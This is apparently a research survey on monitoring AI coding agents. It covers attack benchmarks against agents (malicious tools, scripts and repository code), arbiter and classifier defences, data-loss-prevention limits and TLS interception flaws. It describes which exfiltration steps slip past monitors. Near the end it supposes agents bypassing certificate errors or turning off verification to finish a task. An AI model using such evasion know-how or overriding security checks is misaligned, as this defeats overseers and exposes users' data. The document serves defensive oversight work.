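Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them: a malicious instruction in the task, a malicious tool, a harmful script on the machine, and harmful code in the repository. That made 340 attacks, each paired with a real bug-fixing task.

AgentBouncer cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.4% to 10.6%. When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.9% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it. AgentBouncer denied something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but most programs kept working, and only 0.25% of the calls failed. It added $0.0036 and 47 seconds to an average task. The cost is trivial, but the average task took only a minute without AgentBouncer, so someone waiting for the agent would notice the delay.

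The agent solved far more of its tasks with the arbiter. With the standing permissions alone, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks. When Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checked each tool call, 11.5% of the attacks succeeded, and the classifier blocked so much legitimate work that the agent solved only 1.2% of its tasks.

Most attacks that got past AgentBouncer were small steps that weren't clearly malicious, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In one type of attack, a script added malicious code to a file that runs whenever the user opens a command shell. Five of 20 attempts succeeded because the arbiter received the file's name but not the text being written to it.

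#### How much came from decryption

These results measure the whole system, and much of what AgentBouncer blocks doesn't involve the network. The best evidence about inspecting content comes from a comparison with AgentSentinel, an earlier defence that monitors connections but can't read web addresses or message bodies. In 100 attacks that used the network, AgentSentinel classified the connection to the attacker as safe 32 times, and AgentBouncer did so twice.

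The missing content probably explains part of that gap, but the two systems also differ in how they present events to the language model and when they act. Hostnames alone might also have been enough to stop some attacks. In one, a script tried to send a configuration file to sync.telemetry-collect.net. The arbiter blocked the upload every time, but an ordinary allowlist would also have blocked it without decrypting anything.

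The test attacks sent data to servers that the researchers controlled. Joos and Pradel recognise that attackers can also use legitimate services, where a hostname would be least useful, but they report no separate results for such attacks. Their experiment shows that a numeric address is too little information for a good decision. They never tested AgentBouncer with hostnames alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hostname would be enough.

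### What the three studies tested

| | Suricata's existing rules | ShieldNet | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for a decision | Known byte patterns and event counts | Patterns learned from labelled recordings | Whether the action is safe and fits the task |
| Test material | Generated MCP traffic without attacks | Real tools with hidden attack code | Coding agents under attack |
| Main result | No actionable alerts | 2.2% false alarms and an F-1 score of 0.998 | Successful attacks fell from 99.4% to 10.6% |
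| Comparison with and without decrypted content | Yes, but there was nothing to find | Yes, but possibly without retraining | No |

The results suggest that an overseer who buys a decrypting proxy and loads a standard set of malware rules will learn little about what an agent is doing. ShieldNet and AgentBouncer are more promising because they were designed for agents. ShieldNet is better suited to finding tools with hidden behaviour, while AgentBouncer can flag an action that would be fine in another task. But AgentBouncer needs much more information about the user's work, and the model provider receives some of it unless the overseer runs the arbiter locally.

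### A direct comparison of metadata and content

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence more directly, using records of MCP tool calls instead of captured network traffic. The main dataset had 605 benign sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered tool inputs, outputs or both. One set of detectors received only metadata (tool names, the length of each response and a number computed from the arguments). Another set received numerical summaries of the text.

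The study scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random benign one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors given metadata scored about 0.64, and those given content scored at least 0.89. The best, a fairly simple method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.975.

Zavrak's first attempt at this comparison gave very different results because it divided the sessions at random into training and test sets. A metadata detector scored 0.898, and the score with content was 0.992. Once no task appeared in both sets, these scores fell to 0.640 and 0.891. The drop suggests that the metadata detector had memorised which tools went with which task. Overseers should therefore be wary of any detector tested on tasks from its training data.

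How much better detectors do with content than with metadata depends partly on the dataset. The attacks changed text, so detectors that saw only metadata were likely to do badly. Eight models produced the benign sessions but only one produced the attacked ones, so a detector that read the text might have learned to recognise that model's style. The metadata also differs from what a network observer would see, since TLS hides tool names but leaves timing visible.

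The result supports reading content, but not necessarily decrypting traffic to get it. An overseer can usually collect the arguments and responses of tool calls on the agent's own machine.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would record the destinations, methods and paths, message bodies, and transcript of the same agent runs, then train a separate detector on each record with equal effort. The detector that doesn't see content would have to be a good one, because comparison with a weak one would make decryption look more useful than it is. Pouryousef and colleagues found that encrypted traffic still revealed an agent team's task after they removed every feature based on packet sizes. When Li and colleagues gave eight traffic classifiers only the agent's calls to its model, average accuracy at recognising the kind of work rose by 5.6 percentage points.

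The test attacks should include uploads to approved sites, because supporters and critics of decryption disagree most about those. Each attack needs a harmless counterpart, such as uploading the same amount of test data to the company's own repository. The test should also include tools that return false information. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) notes that such attacks leave no trace in either of the two kinds of evidence it examines, and that detecting them would require a classifier that reads the tools' output.

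Researchers also have to remove accidental clues. The same models should produce the benign and malicious runs, or a detector could score well by recognising the attacker's model. Canale and Soulis cite a benchmark in which a classifier identified the model behind encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy. The laboratory's network can also distort the results. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, connections to reserved addresses succeeded because the test network answered them, so the attacks left a different pattern than they would in real use.

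A detector's test set should contain many runs, most of them ordinary work. If a detector raises no false alarms in $n$ independent benign runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign runs without a false alarm, far more than Li and colleagues had in their test set.

Their dataset would still be a good place to start, because it includes the agents' logs. Researchers could train a detector on the text of the logs and compare it with the traffic classifiers on the same runs. To test decryption itself, they would also have to record the decrypted traffic of programs the agents start, which transcripts often omit.

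## The limits of data-loss-prevention tools

Data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive data instead of attacks. A company specifies which data must not leave, such as card numbers or customer records, and the tool searches outgoing content for it. When the tool finds a match, it blocks the message, removes the sensitive part or raises an alarm. Many companies already use such a tool to supervise employees, and they may be tempted to use it on their agents' traffic too.

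A data-loss-prevention (DLP) tool on the network needs TLS interception to read most of an agent's encrypted traffic, as Cloudflare's *Data loss prevention* explains. Calls to the model can be an exception, because a company can have its agents send their prompts to a gateway that reads them and forwards them to the model provider. No proxy then has to impersonate the provider. Cloudflare sells such a gateway, and *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one at a payments company. DLP tools can also run on laptops or inside email and file-storage services.

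### How the tools recognise data

The simplest way to detect sensitive data is to match a pattern. Microsoft's *Credit card number* defines a card number as 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn check. The check doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. A number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. This pattern catches a real card number that an agent pastes into a bug report, but about one random number in ten also passes the check, so a long order number can set off a false alarm.

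Weaker patterns need supporting evidence. A US Social Security number is only nine digits, so an example rule in Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* also requires a name, birth date or account number within 250 characters. The rule misses one Social Security number in the example because the 250 characters end partway through the name. Customers can adjust how much evidence a rule requires. Requiring more reduces false alarms but misses more data.

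With exact matching, the company uploads hashes of its actual records, up to 100 million rows in Microsoft's version, and the tool compares them with hashes of the text it scans. This catches a real customer's Social Security number and ignores an invented one in test data. But according to Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types*, the main value in each record must follow a defined pattern. A customer list with only names and private notes would probably get through.

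A document fingerprint is a hash of the wording of a whole document, usually a form. Microsoft gives the example of fingerprinting a blank patent form so that the tool can catch copies employees have filled in. In the strictest mode, the tool misses any copy with even a small change, and a new footer or file format can be enough. Customers can set the tool to match as little as 30% of the text, but Microsoft still says it misses documents that don't contain all of the form's text.

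Data-loss-prevention tools can act on a label that someone gives a file, such as "Highly Confidential", whatever the file's wording. This protects a strategy memo that contains no recognisable numbers, but not a copy that nobody labelled. Microsoft plans to address part of this gap in its Cowork assistant. From January 2027, a new control should exclude unlabelled files and emails that software has already classified as sensitive, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

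Trained classifiers are designed to recognise what a text is about. *Data Loss Prevention* (2026), Cloudflare's changelog for the product, describes one that can recognise a prompt about a confidential merger even if the prompt never uses the word "merger" or names the companies. It works only on prompts to four chatbots. Another classifier detects source code. Since July 2026 it has evaluated only whole code files of at least 500 characters, because partial scans caused too many false alarms. A coding agent that quoted a dozen lines of private code in a public bug report would therefore not trigger it.

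### Content that the tools do not scan

A DLP tool can search only text that it can extract. Microsoft's tool for laptops doesn't decrypt protected files to scan them. Cloudflare's proxy scans message bodies but not headers. It reads plain text, modern Office documents, PDFs and ZIP archives of these, and has separate support for images. To read text in images, Cisco Umbrella requires at least 300 dots per inch, 10-point type and English, according to its *Supported File and Form Types*. Most computer screens have fewer dots per inch, so the tool may be unable to read the screenshots that many agents take.

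Makers also limit how much their tools scan. The figures below come from Broadcom's *Maximum Size for File Processing in DLP*, Skyhigh Security's *DLP File Processing*, Cisco's *Supported File and Form Types*, Forcepoint's *File Size Limits* and Palo Alto Networks' description of its archive scanning.

| Maker | Limit on a full scan | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 30 MB by default | Servers scan the first 30 MB; laptops skip the file |
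| Skyhigh Security | 50 MB by default | The tool checks only details such as name and size |
| Cisco | 50 MB, or 100 files nested ten levels deep | The customer can block files over 50 MB |
| Forcepoint | 100 MB for some functions | The tool checks name, size and a fingerprint of the file's two ends |
| Palo Alto Networks | 125 MB of text from an archive, 1,024 files, eight levels | A separate rule can flag the archive |

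An overseer has to decide what happens to files that the tool can't scan. Broadcom's *How to Block Large File Uploads Exceeding CloudSOC Content Inspection Limits* says that oversized uploads typically pass through CloudSOC unscanned unless the customer adds a rule. Cisco presents blocking them as the safer choice. Blocking is right for most office work, but a coding agent may have to upload large build files every day. The size limits matter most for database exports and archives. They would not affect the 60 KB upload to jdoe42's repository.

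### Agents change the text as part of their work

Altered or reworded content can escape matching, and agents constantly alter content without trying to hide anything. They summarise reports, translate emails, turn spreadsheets into charts and convert files from one format to another. The upload to jdoe42, for example, had to be encoded because codehost.example accepts files only in a special text encoding. A scanner that doesn't reverse the encoding can't find the customers' names. If the agent had instead written that three of the company's largest customers were behind on their payments, it would have revealed a secret without repeating any value from the list.

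Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured how well a detector finds private data in the output of AI agents. They gave teams of agents 485 scenarios involving such data, with no attacker, and recorded the agents' messages, tool calls, stored notes and other output. The agents often reworded their tasks when they delegated work. The researchers knew which values were private, so they could count how many the detector found.

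The detector first used patterns and software that recognises names and similar items. It found 85.0% of values such as names and addresses, 65.1% of values with a fixed format, such as account numbers, and 36.0% of values that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as internal notes. It found 85.3% of the fixed-format values in messages between agents but only 39.2% in the arguments of tool calls, probably because a bare field has no surrounding words to help identify it. The low rate in tool calls is discouraging because agents use them to send data out.

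Some of these misses were easy to fix. When the researchers added a rule for local phone numbers, the detection rate for those numbers rose from 19.6% to 99.3%. But all their adjustments together raised overall detection only from 62.9% to 66.7%. An overseer who tunes a DLP tool to the company's own data will probably still miss much of the data whose sensitivity depends on its meaning.

An automatic estimate found that 15.7% of detections were correct. This figure is too low, because the estimate counted other sensitive data as mistakes. The researchers checked 40 of the supposed mistakes by hand and found that 35% contained sensitive content. Many of the rest were field labels or agents' names, such as "A1", that the detector had mistaken for personal data.

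Ogundoyin and Ikram then built a full system that removes or disguises private values before they reach an agent without permission to see them. It cut unauthorised disclosures from 96.7% to 29.25% of cases. Its detector had missed the private value in 95.5% of the remaining disclosures. The system's language-model judge didn't read tool calls.

### Copilot and the confidential emails

In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, was summarising emails labelled confidential. Microsoft confirmed in February that this happened even where customers had set a data-loss-prevention (DLP) policy to prevent it, according to Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026). Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the failure to a code error that affected the Sent Items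 and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected and that a fix followed in February.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, refers to privacy breaches. According to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. That would make the harm much smaller, but the control still failed at its main job. Customers had set the policy to keep these emails out of the assistant's answers, even for people who could read the originals. A summary may also lack the original's label, so a later DLP check could let it through.

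TLS interception would have helped little because Copilot read the emails inside Microsoft's own service. A customer's proxy could at most have intercepted the finished summary on its way to someone with permission to read the email.

The control also has gaps when it works as designed. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that the control didn't scan files that users uploaded into prompts, and didn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. A labelled file could still appear in an answer's citations, and policy changes could take four hours to apply. Some gaps remained when Bertram tested the control in October (*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, 2026). Microsoft has been closing others, and announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* that it would extend the protection from its own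 cloud storage to files stored anywhere, including on the user's machine.

Some Copilot stories do not involve a DLP failure. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026), published in June, reported a security flaw that could have let an attacker steal data. A viral video about Copilot leaking a layoff plan was a joke, as *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains. The risk behind the joke is real, because employees often have permission to open far more files than anyone intended, and Copilot makes those files easy to find.

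### How many alarms are real

The precision formula given earlier for traffic classifiers also applies to DLP tools, and leaks may be even rarer than malicious runs. If one request in 100,000 is a leak, ten million requests would include 100 leaks. A tool that catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 would catch 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 106 would be real.

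Catching every leak would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, to one in 101. But if the tool wrongly flagged only one harmless request in 100,000, about half of its alarms would be real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about tools that detect break-ins. He imagined a small office with a million log entries and two intrusions a day. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 meant that only about 2% of alarms were real, and he expected staff to stop paying attention to the alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that people in the field still lacked a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

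At a million requests a day, the tool in the example would raise about 1,000 alarms. If each took five minutes to check, that would be full-time work for about ten people. The company could let the tool act without human review, but false alarms would then disrupt the agents' work. The payments company's gateway, for instance, can block a request or mask the sensitive part, but a model that receives a masked date of birth can't apply an age limit. The gateway can also substitute a realistic fake value and restore the real one in the reply.

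The leak rate of one in 100,000 is a guess, and an overseer can raise the rate among scanned transfers by scanning only the riskier ones. Downloads pose little risk, as do uploads to the company's own systems, so the overseer might scan only uploads to sites where outsiders can receive data. If one in 1,000 of those uploads were a leak, nearly half of the alarms would be real.

The overseer also has to decide what counts as a false alarm. Cyberhaven, a security company, classified 34.8% of the data that workers sent to AI tools as sensitive, according to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026). Much of that data may have been sent with permission. An agent that fixes a billing system may need real customer records, and it sends whatever it reads to its approved model provider. A DLP tool could correctly recognise those records as sensitive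 and still raise an alarm about a permitted transfer.

Data-loss-prevention tools let through far more authorised disclosures when they check the recipient as well as the content. When Ogundoyin and Ikram's system removed every private value it detected, only 20.5% of authorised disclosures got through. When it also checked who would receive the value, 94.1% did, and unauthorised disclosures rose by less than one percentage point.

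### Alarms that are usually right

Supporters of DLP reply that much of this criticism expects too much of it. They argue that it can stop careless leaks, in which nobody has changed the data, even if it can't stop a determined thief. For example, an agent might copy a configuration file into a public repository with a password still in it.

Secrets with a known format are especially easy to recognise. Cloudflare gives its own API credentials a fixed prefix and a 32-bit checksum. Random text after the prefix has about a one in four billion chance of passing the checksum, compared with one in ten for the Luhn check. A company can also search for exact copies of its own passwords and keys. If a proxy keeps the real credentials away from the agent, as described earlier, the agent should never send one, so any match deserves attention.

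Similarly, an overseer can plant a marker, or canary, by putting a unique string in a file that should never leave and searching outgoing traffic for it. The marker would miss many leaks, because an agent that summarises the file will probably leave the string out. But suppose it caught 30% of leaks and gave a false alarm once in ten million harmless requests, perhaps when someone made a legitimate backup. With the same leak rate of one in 100,000, about 97% of its alarms would be real.

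The system in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* hides markers in documents and checks for them before a document reaches the model, so the model can't reword the text before the check. An overseer who controls the agent's machine or gateway could make the same check there without intercepting TLS.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can assess what a message means, so it can catch leaks that contain none of the original words. Ogundoyin and Ikram's language-model judge still detected a disclosure after "pending harassment lawsuit" had been changed to "pending legal matter". In a small test, it found 39 of 40 private values and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless texts, but with so few harmless texts, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

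*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) has larger samples. A reviewer based on Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, caught all 100 exfiltration attempts. It caught 83.8% of all the problems in the test, which included prompt injections and hallucinations, but flagged 11.4% of harmless conversations. A reviewer based on another open model, Qwen3, flagged 2.2% of harmless conversations but caught only 43.4% of the problems.

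Of the conversations that Qwen3 flagged, 95.2% were real problems, but the published rates imply that about half of all the test conversations were problems. If only one in 100,000 were, about one in 5,100 Qwen3 alarms would be real, and about one in 13,600 Gemma 4 alarms. The researchers set one alarm threshold in advance and used it for both models, which explains part of the difference.

Language models are therefore better suited to checking alarms from a cheaper tool. Suppose the DLP tool in the earlier example passed its alarms to one of these reviewers, and the two made their mistakes independently:

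| | Leaks caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| DLP tool alone | 95% | 1 in 106 |
| Followed by Gemma 4 | 80% | 1 in 15 |
| Followed by Qwen3 | 41% | 1 in 6 |

These figures are probably optimistic, because both tools may flag the same harmless messages. The reviewer also can't catch anything the DLP tool missed, such as a reworded secret, unless the overseer sends the reviewer more of the traffic and accepts more false alarms.

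Delay is a bigger obstacle to these reviews than price. Joos and Pradel's language-model arbiter took about six seconds per decision, which is tolerable for an occasional suspicious upload but not for every request. It made about eight decisions for $0.0036. At that price, reviewing a million requests would cost around $450, and reviewing only the 1,000 or so that a DLP tool flagged would cost less than a dollar.

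## How interception weakens security

When a proxy decrypts an agent's traffic, the agent's connection across the internet is only as safe as the proxy makes it. Many commercial proxies used to make connections much less safe than an ordinary browser would have. Most of the evidence is eight to eleven years old and concerns people's browsers, so applying it to agents requires some care.

### How a website can detect a proxy

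*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma et al., 2017) presents a way for a website to detect that a proxy has intercepted a visitor's connection. A browser's requests include a User-Agent header that gives its name and version. Its ClientHello, the message that opens an encrypted connection, also helps identify it, because each browser supports certain ciphers and extensions and lists them in a certain order. An intercepting proxy usually passes on the header but sends its own ClientHello. If the header names Firefox but the ClientHello offers a cipher that Firefox has never supported, another program must have made the connection.

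The strongest sign of interception was heartbeat, a TLS extension that none of the four main browsers had ever supported. It appeared in 82% of the intercepted connections. Nearly all of the ClientHellos recorded from 104 products were unique, so the product responsible for an interception could often be identified.

They applied the method to 7.75 billion handshakes from three places. The first was Mozilla's update servers, which Firefox contacts about once a day. The second was a group of shopping sites that loaded an invisible image from a server that recorded each visitor's handshake. The third was Cloudflare, which then carried about 5% of web traffic and supplied a random sample of its connections.

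To measure the effect on security, the researchers graded ClientHellos on a four-step scale:

- A: as secure as a modern browser.
- B: not ideal, but open to no known attack.
- C: open to a known attack, for example because it offers RC4, an old cipher with known weaknesses.
- F: so weak that an attacker between the proxy and the site could intercept and decrypt the connection.

The researchers graded both the browser named in the header and the ClientHello that actually arrived, then compared the grades. If they could identify the proxy, they also considered how it had performed in their laboratory tests.

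| Where and when | Connections intercepted | Of those, less secure | Of those, graded F | Of those, more secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers, February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites, August–September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Shopping sites, network proxies only | Not given | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |
| Cloudflare in the US, May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

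Earlier studies had found that proxies intercepted only 0.2% to 0.4% of connections.

The paper's introduction states that 97% of the intercepted Firefox connections became less secure, but the results don't support that. The individual changes of grade add up to about 66%, as in the table. Bursztein, one of the researchers, later gave 65% for Firefox and 62.3% for the shopping sites, but the second figure covers network proxies alone.

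The row for network proxies is the most relevant to an overseer because it covers the kind of device that companies install. The Firefox row is less useful because nearly half of the intercepted connections came from software on Android phones, mostly on mobile carriers' networks, and the researchers couldn't tell which apps were responsible. On the shopping sites, antivirus programs accounted for 58% of the interceptions that the researchers could attribute to a product, and company proxies for 35%.

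An F means an attacker in the right place could have read the connection. The study didn't look for actual attacks. It may overstate the harm done by a typical proxy, because its method misses proxies that copy the browser's ClientHello exactly, and those are probably among the more careful ones.

The Cloudflare figure is the least reliable. The researchers first calculated an interception rate of 31%, much of it probably due to automated programs that claimed to be browsers, including command-line tools such as curl. They removed as much of this traffic as they could and kept only traffic from large US networks that mainly serve ordinary users. Agents connect largely through such tools, so the study leaves out the traffic most like theirs.

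### Why the connections were weaker

Durumeric and colleagues also tested 12 network proxies with their default settings between January and March 2016. Blue Coat's proxy, which copied the browser's list of ciphers, left security unchanged. Six others weakened it, and five introduced severe flaws. Of those five, two offered "export" ciphers, which were made deliberately weak in the 1990s. Microsoft's proxy didn't check sites' certificates at all, WebTitan's check was broken, and Check Point's proxy accepted expired certificates.

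Products that intercept traffic on the user's own machine did no better. Of 20 antivirus and parental-control products, 18 weakened connections and 10 introduced severe flaws. Some came with encryption libraries that were years out of date, and in others the makers had made mistakes writing or altering the TLS code themselves.

Customers could have improved many of the network proxies by changing their settings, but the settings were hard to use. Cisco's device, for example, had an undocumented text box for choosing ciphers, with no list of the available ones. The researchers also examined Firefox connections from 25 large networks with high interception rates, mainly at financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions, and found that interception had weakened security on 24 of them.

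Even a proxy graded A might be less safe than a browser, because browsers make further checks that the grades don't cover. Chrome and Firefox, for instance, check certificates against lists they receive of those that issuers have withdrawn. None of the tested products supported such checks, and a browser behind a proxy can't make them itself.

### Tests of company appliances in 2017 and 2018

Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018) reported more thorough tests in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*. They examined 13 appliances with default settings between July 2017 and March 2018, and presented each with a range of faulty certificates.

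Four appliances accepted any certificate. One of them, Comodo's, had a checkbox for accepting all certificates, but unticking it made no difference. A fifth appliance accepted self-signed certificates. Anyone able to redirect traffic between one of these five appliances and codehost.example could have posed as the site. The agent's program would have received a valid certificate from the appliance, so it would have sent its access token and code to the impostor.

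Three appliances, from Trend Micro, McAfee and Cacheguard, came with a CA key that was the same in every installation. An attacker could install a copy, extract the key and impersonate any website to another customer's users, unless that customer had replaced the key. Cacheguard claimed in its documentation that the appliance created a new key during installation. McAfee included a comment in its certificate advising customers to create their own CA, but did not warn them during setup.

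The appliances also protected their keys poorly. On seven of them, any account could read the file holding the CA's private key. One of those files was encrypted, but the researchers found its passphrase with a dictionary of common English words.

These faults were hard for users to notice. Most appliances used TLS 1.2 to connect to the browser even when they had accepted an older version from the site, so the browser reported a stronger connection than the one that crossed the internet. Browsers caught some problems, but a user's protection could depend on which browser they used. Two appliances passed on certificates with the wrong site name, and Firefox blocked them. When Comodo's appliance passed on a self-signed certificate, Firefox blocked it but Chrome accepted it.

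Interception was off by default on 12 of the 13 appliances, so most of these flaws affected only customers who had turned it on.

#### Which flaws the makers fixed

Several products appeared in more than one round of tests, and both groups of researchers reported the flaws to the makers. The results were mixed:

| Product | Improvement | Problem that remained or appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Management Gateway | Began checking certificates | Still supported nothing newer than TLS 1.0 |
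| Cisco's web security appliance | Dropped RC4 and export ciphers | A newer version accepted some expired certificates and very short keys that the previous one had blocked |
| WebTitan | Closed one known attack | Still checked no certificates, and began accepting SSL 3.0, an obsolete predecessor of TLS |
| Sophos | Dropped RC4 | Still accepted sites with very short keys |
| Untangle | Dropped RC4 | Trusted a CA whose key an attacker could break within four hours |
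| Fortinet | Closed one known attack in September 2016 | Not tested again |
| A10 | Added a setup guide that recommends better ciphers | Not tested again |

Durumeric and colleagues often received no reply, and several makers said customers were responsible for secure settings. Waked and colleagues heard back from three of the six companies they contacted after their first tests. One of these, Netgate, which makes pfSense, said it opposed interception on principle but included the feature because many customers asked for it.

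These tests show that a proxy can be unsafe even when a security company makes it, and that an update can introduce flaws as well as fix them. They are weak evidence about any particular product in 2026.

### What TLS 1.3 solves

TLS 1.3 appeared in August 2018, a few months after Waked and colleagues finished testing. It removed the weak ciphers behind many of the bad grades, so a proxy can't use RC4 or an export cipher when it connects to a site over TLS 1.3. But a proxy may still accept older versions for sites that need them, and even one that uses only TLS 1.3 could have the worst flaws in both studies, missing certificate checks and shared CA keys.

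Interception products also held back TLS 1.3. Bursztein writes that devices on the network helped to delay its release in browsers. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* explains that a TLS 1.3 ClientHello still gives its highest version as 1.2, and lists the real one in an extension, because some network devices reject version numbers they don't recognise.

Comparable tests of newer proxies are hard to find. In March 2019, Fisher and Valenta reported in *Monsters in the Middleboxes* that interception was still common. They also released a free tool for detecting it and a dashboard of what Cloudflare observed. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) describes broad agreement among researchers that interception significantly weakens connections. That agreement is useful evidence, but it can't replace tests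 of current products.

#### Letting the client check again

The survey describes a proposed TLS extension that could reduce the harm by having the proxy forward the site's real certificate, which interception otherwise hides from the client. The client could then check the certificate and decide whether to continue. This would have exposed many of the careless proxies in the tests, but it wouldn't help against a dishonest proxy, which could forward the real certificate while connecting to someone else.

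Other designs change TLS more deeply. In maTLS, every proxy on the route has its own certificate and reports to the client the security settings of its connection. In mbTLS, the client agrees to each proxy and uses special hardware to verify which software the proxy is running. According to the survey, companies are unlikely to adopt designs that need both the client's and the website's cooperation, because none of the 19 uses of decryption it examined gave both sides a strong reason to support it. For example, a site such as codehost.example gains nothing by helping a customer search outgoing messages for leaks.

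#### A version of TLS for monitoring

Some banks took a different approach and backed Enterprise Transport Security (ETS), a variant of TLS 1.3 that makes monitoring easier inside a company's network. In the key exchange described in the first section, the server picks a new secret $b$ for each session. With ETS, it keeps the same $b$ and gives a copy to the monitoring devices. A device that records the client's $g^a$ can then compute

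$$(g^a)^b = g^{ab}$$

and decrypt the session without acting as a proxy.

ETS removes forward secrecy, the property that a stolen key can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Anyone who steals $b$ can decrypt every recorded session that used it. ETS has an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities for this reason, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called on people not to use it. According to the survey, some of the criticism is misplaced because ordinary TLS still protects the part of the connection that crosses the public internet. But an overseer's recordings of agents' traffic would become as sensitive as the traffic itself.

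### Warnings from the US government

In March 2017, soon after Durumeric and colleagues published their results, the US government's computer emergency team (US-CERT) issued an alert titled *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*. US-CERT advised organisations to weigh the advantages and drawbacks before intercepting traffic, and to make sure that their product checks certificates and passes any warnings on to the user, but it didn't tell them to stop intercepting traffic.

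US-CERT also suggested a simple test using badssl.com, a website with deliberately faulty certificates. If a program refuses one of these certificates when connected directly, it should also refuse the connection through the proxy. Several of the appliances that Waked and colleagues later tested would have failed this minimum standard. In *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks and “HTTPS Inspection Products”*, the US health department (HHS) repeated the warning to organisations that handle medical records.

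Makers disputed how far the alert applied to them. F5 replied that its product avoided nearly all the risks "when properly configured", since customers' settings determine most of its security. That may be true, but it doesn't protect a customer who keeps poor settings. Palo Alto Networks (2017) said that its firewalls don't alter the encryption settings that the client and the site negotiate. This addresses the criticism about weak ciphers but not certificate checks.

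The National Security Agency (NSA) published its own advisory in November 2019. According to the extract in Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019), the main danger of putting a certificate authority (CA) in an inspection product is that someone may misuse it to issue certificates. An attacker could also use the CA to sign malicious software, and machines that trust the CA might accept it. The NSA described the risks as "not inconsequential" but said organisations could reduce them. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommended the advisory to administrators in *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) and referred them to its own earlier alert.

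The government's advice gives limited support to both sides of the dispute. Neither agency opposed inspection, but both treated it as a source of risk that an organisation has to justify and manage.

### What carries over to agents

A proxy that checks certificates poorly endangers an agent's connections just as it does a person's. If it accepts an impostor's certificate for codehost.example, the impostor receives whatever the agent sends. Credential substitution can make this worse, because the proxy replaces the agent's placeholder with the real token before it forwards the request. The impostor would then obtain a credential that the agent never had.

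But an agent's tools never had some of the protections that a browser loses to interception. Browsers implement many of their extra checks in their own code, so the TLS libraries behind command-line tools and scripts don't include them. Programs other than browsers have also had serious flaws in their basic checks. Durumeric and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Georgiev and colleagues, who found flaws in how such programs, including developer tools from Amazon and PayPal, validate certificates.

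A good proxy could make some agents' connections safer. In the browser study, 14% of the intercepted Cloudflare connections became more secure, mostly because the proxy offered better ciphers than an outdated browser did. A coding agent building an old project may also use an outdated TLS library and an outdated list of trusted CAs. An up-to-date proxy would make up for both on the part of the connection that crosses the internet. This would need testing, since none of these studies measured agents' tools behind a proxy.

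Agents may also handle warnings less well than people do. Seven of the 13 appliances that Waked and colleagues tested responded to a bad certificate by redirecting the browser to an error page, which a person can read but a script might save as the file it requested. The agent would then try to fix the wrong problem. Two of the appliances offered a way to continue despite the error. An agent determined to finish its task might, like a person, choose that option without understanding the risk.

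### When a program rejects the proxy

Because an agent's programs use separate trust stores, one of them may reject the proxy's certificate in the middle of a task. The right fix is to add the proxy's certificate authority to that program's trust store, but the agent may instead turn off certificate verification because that is quicker.

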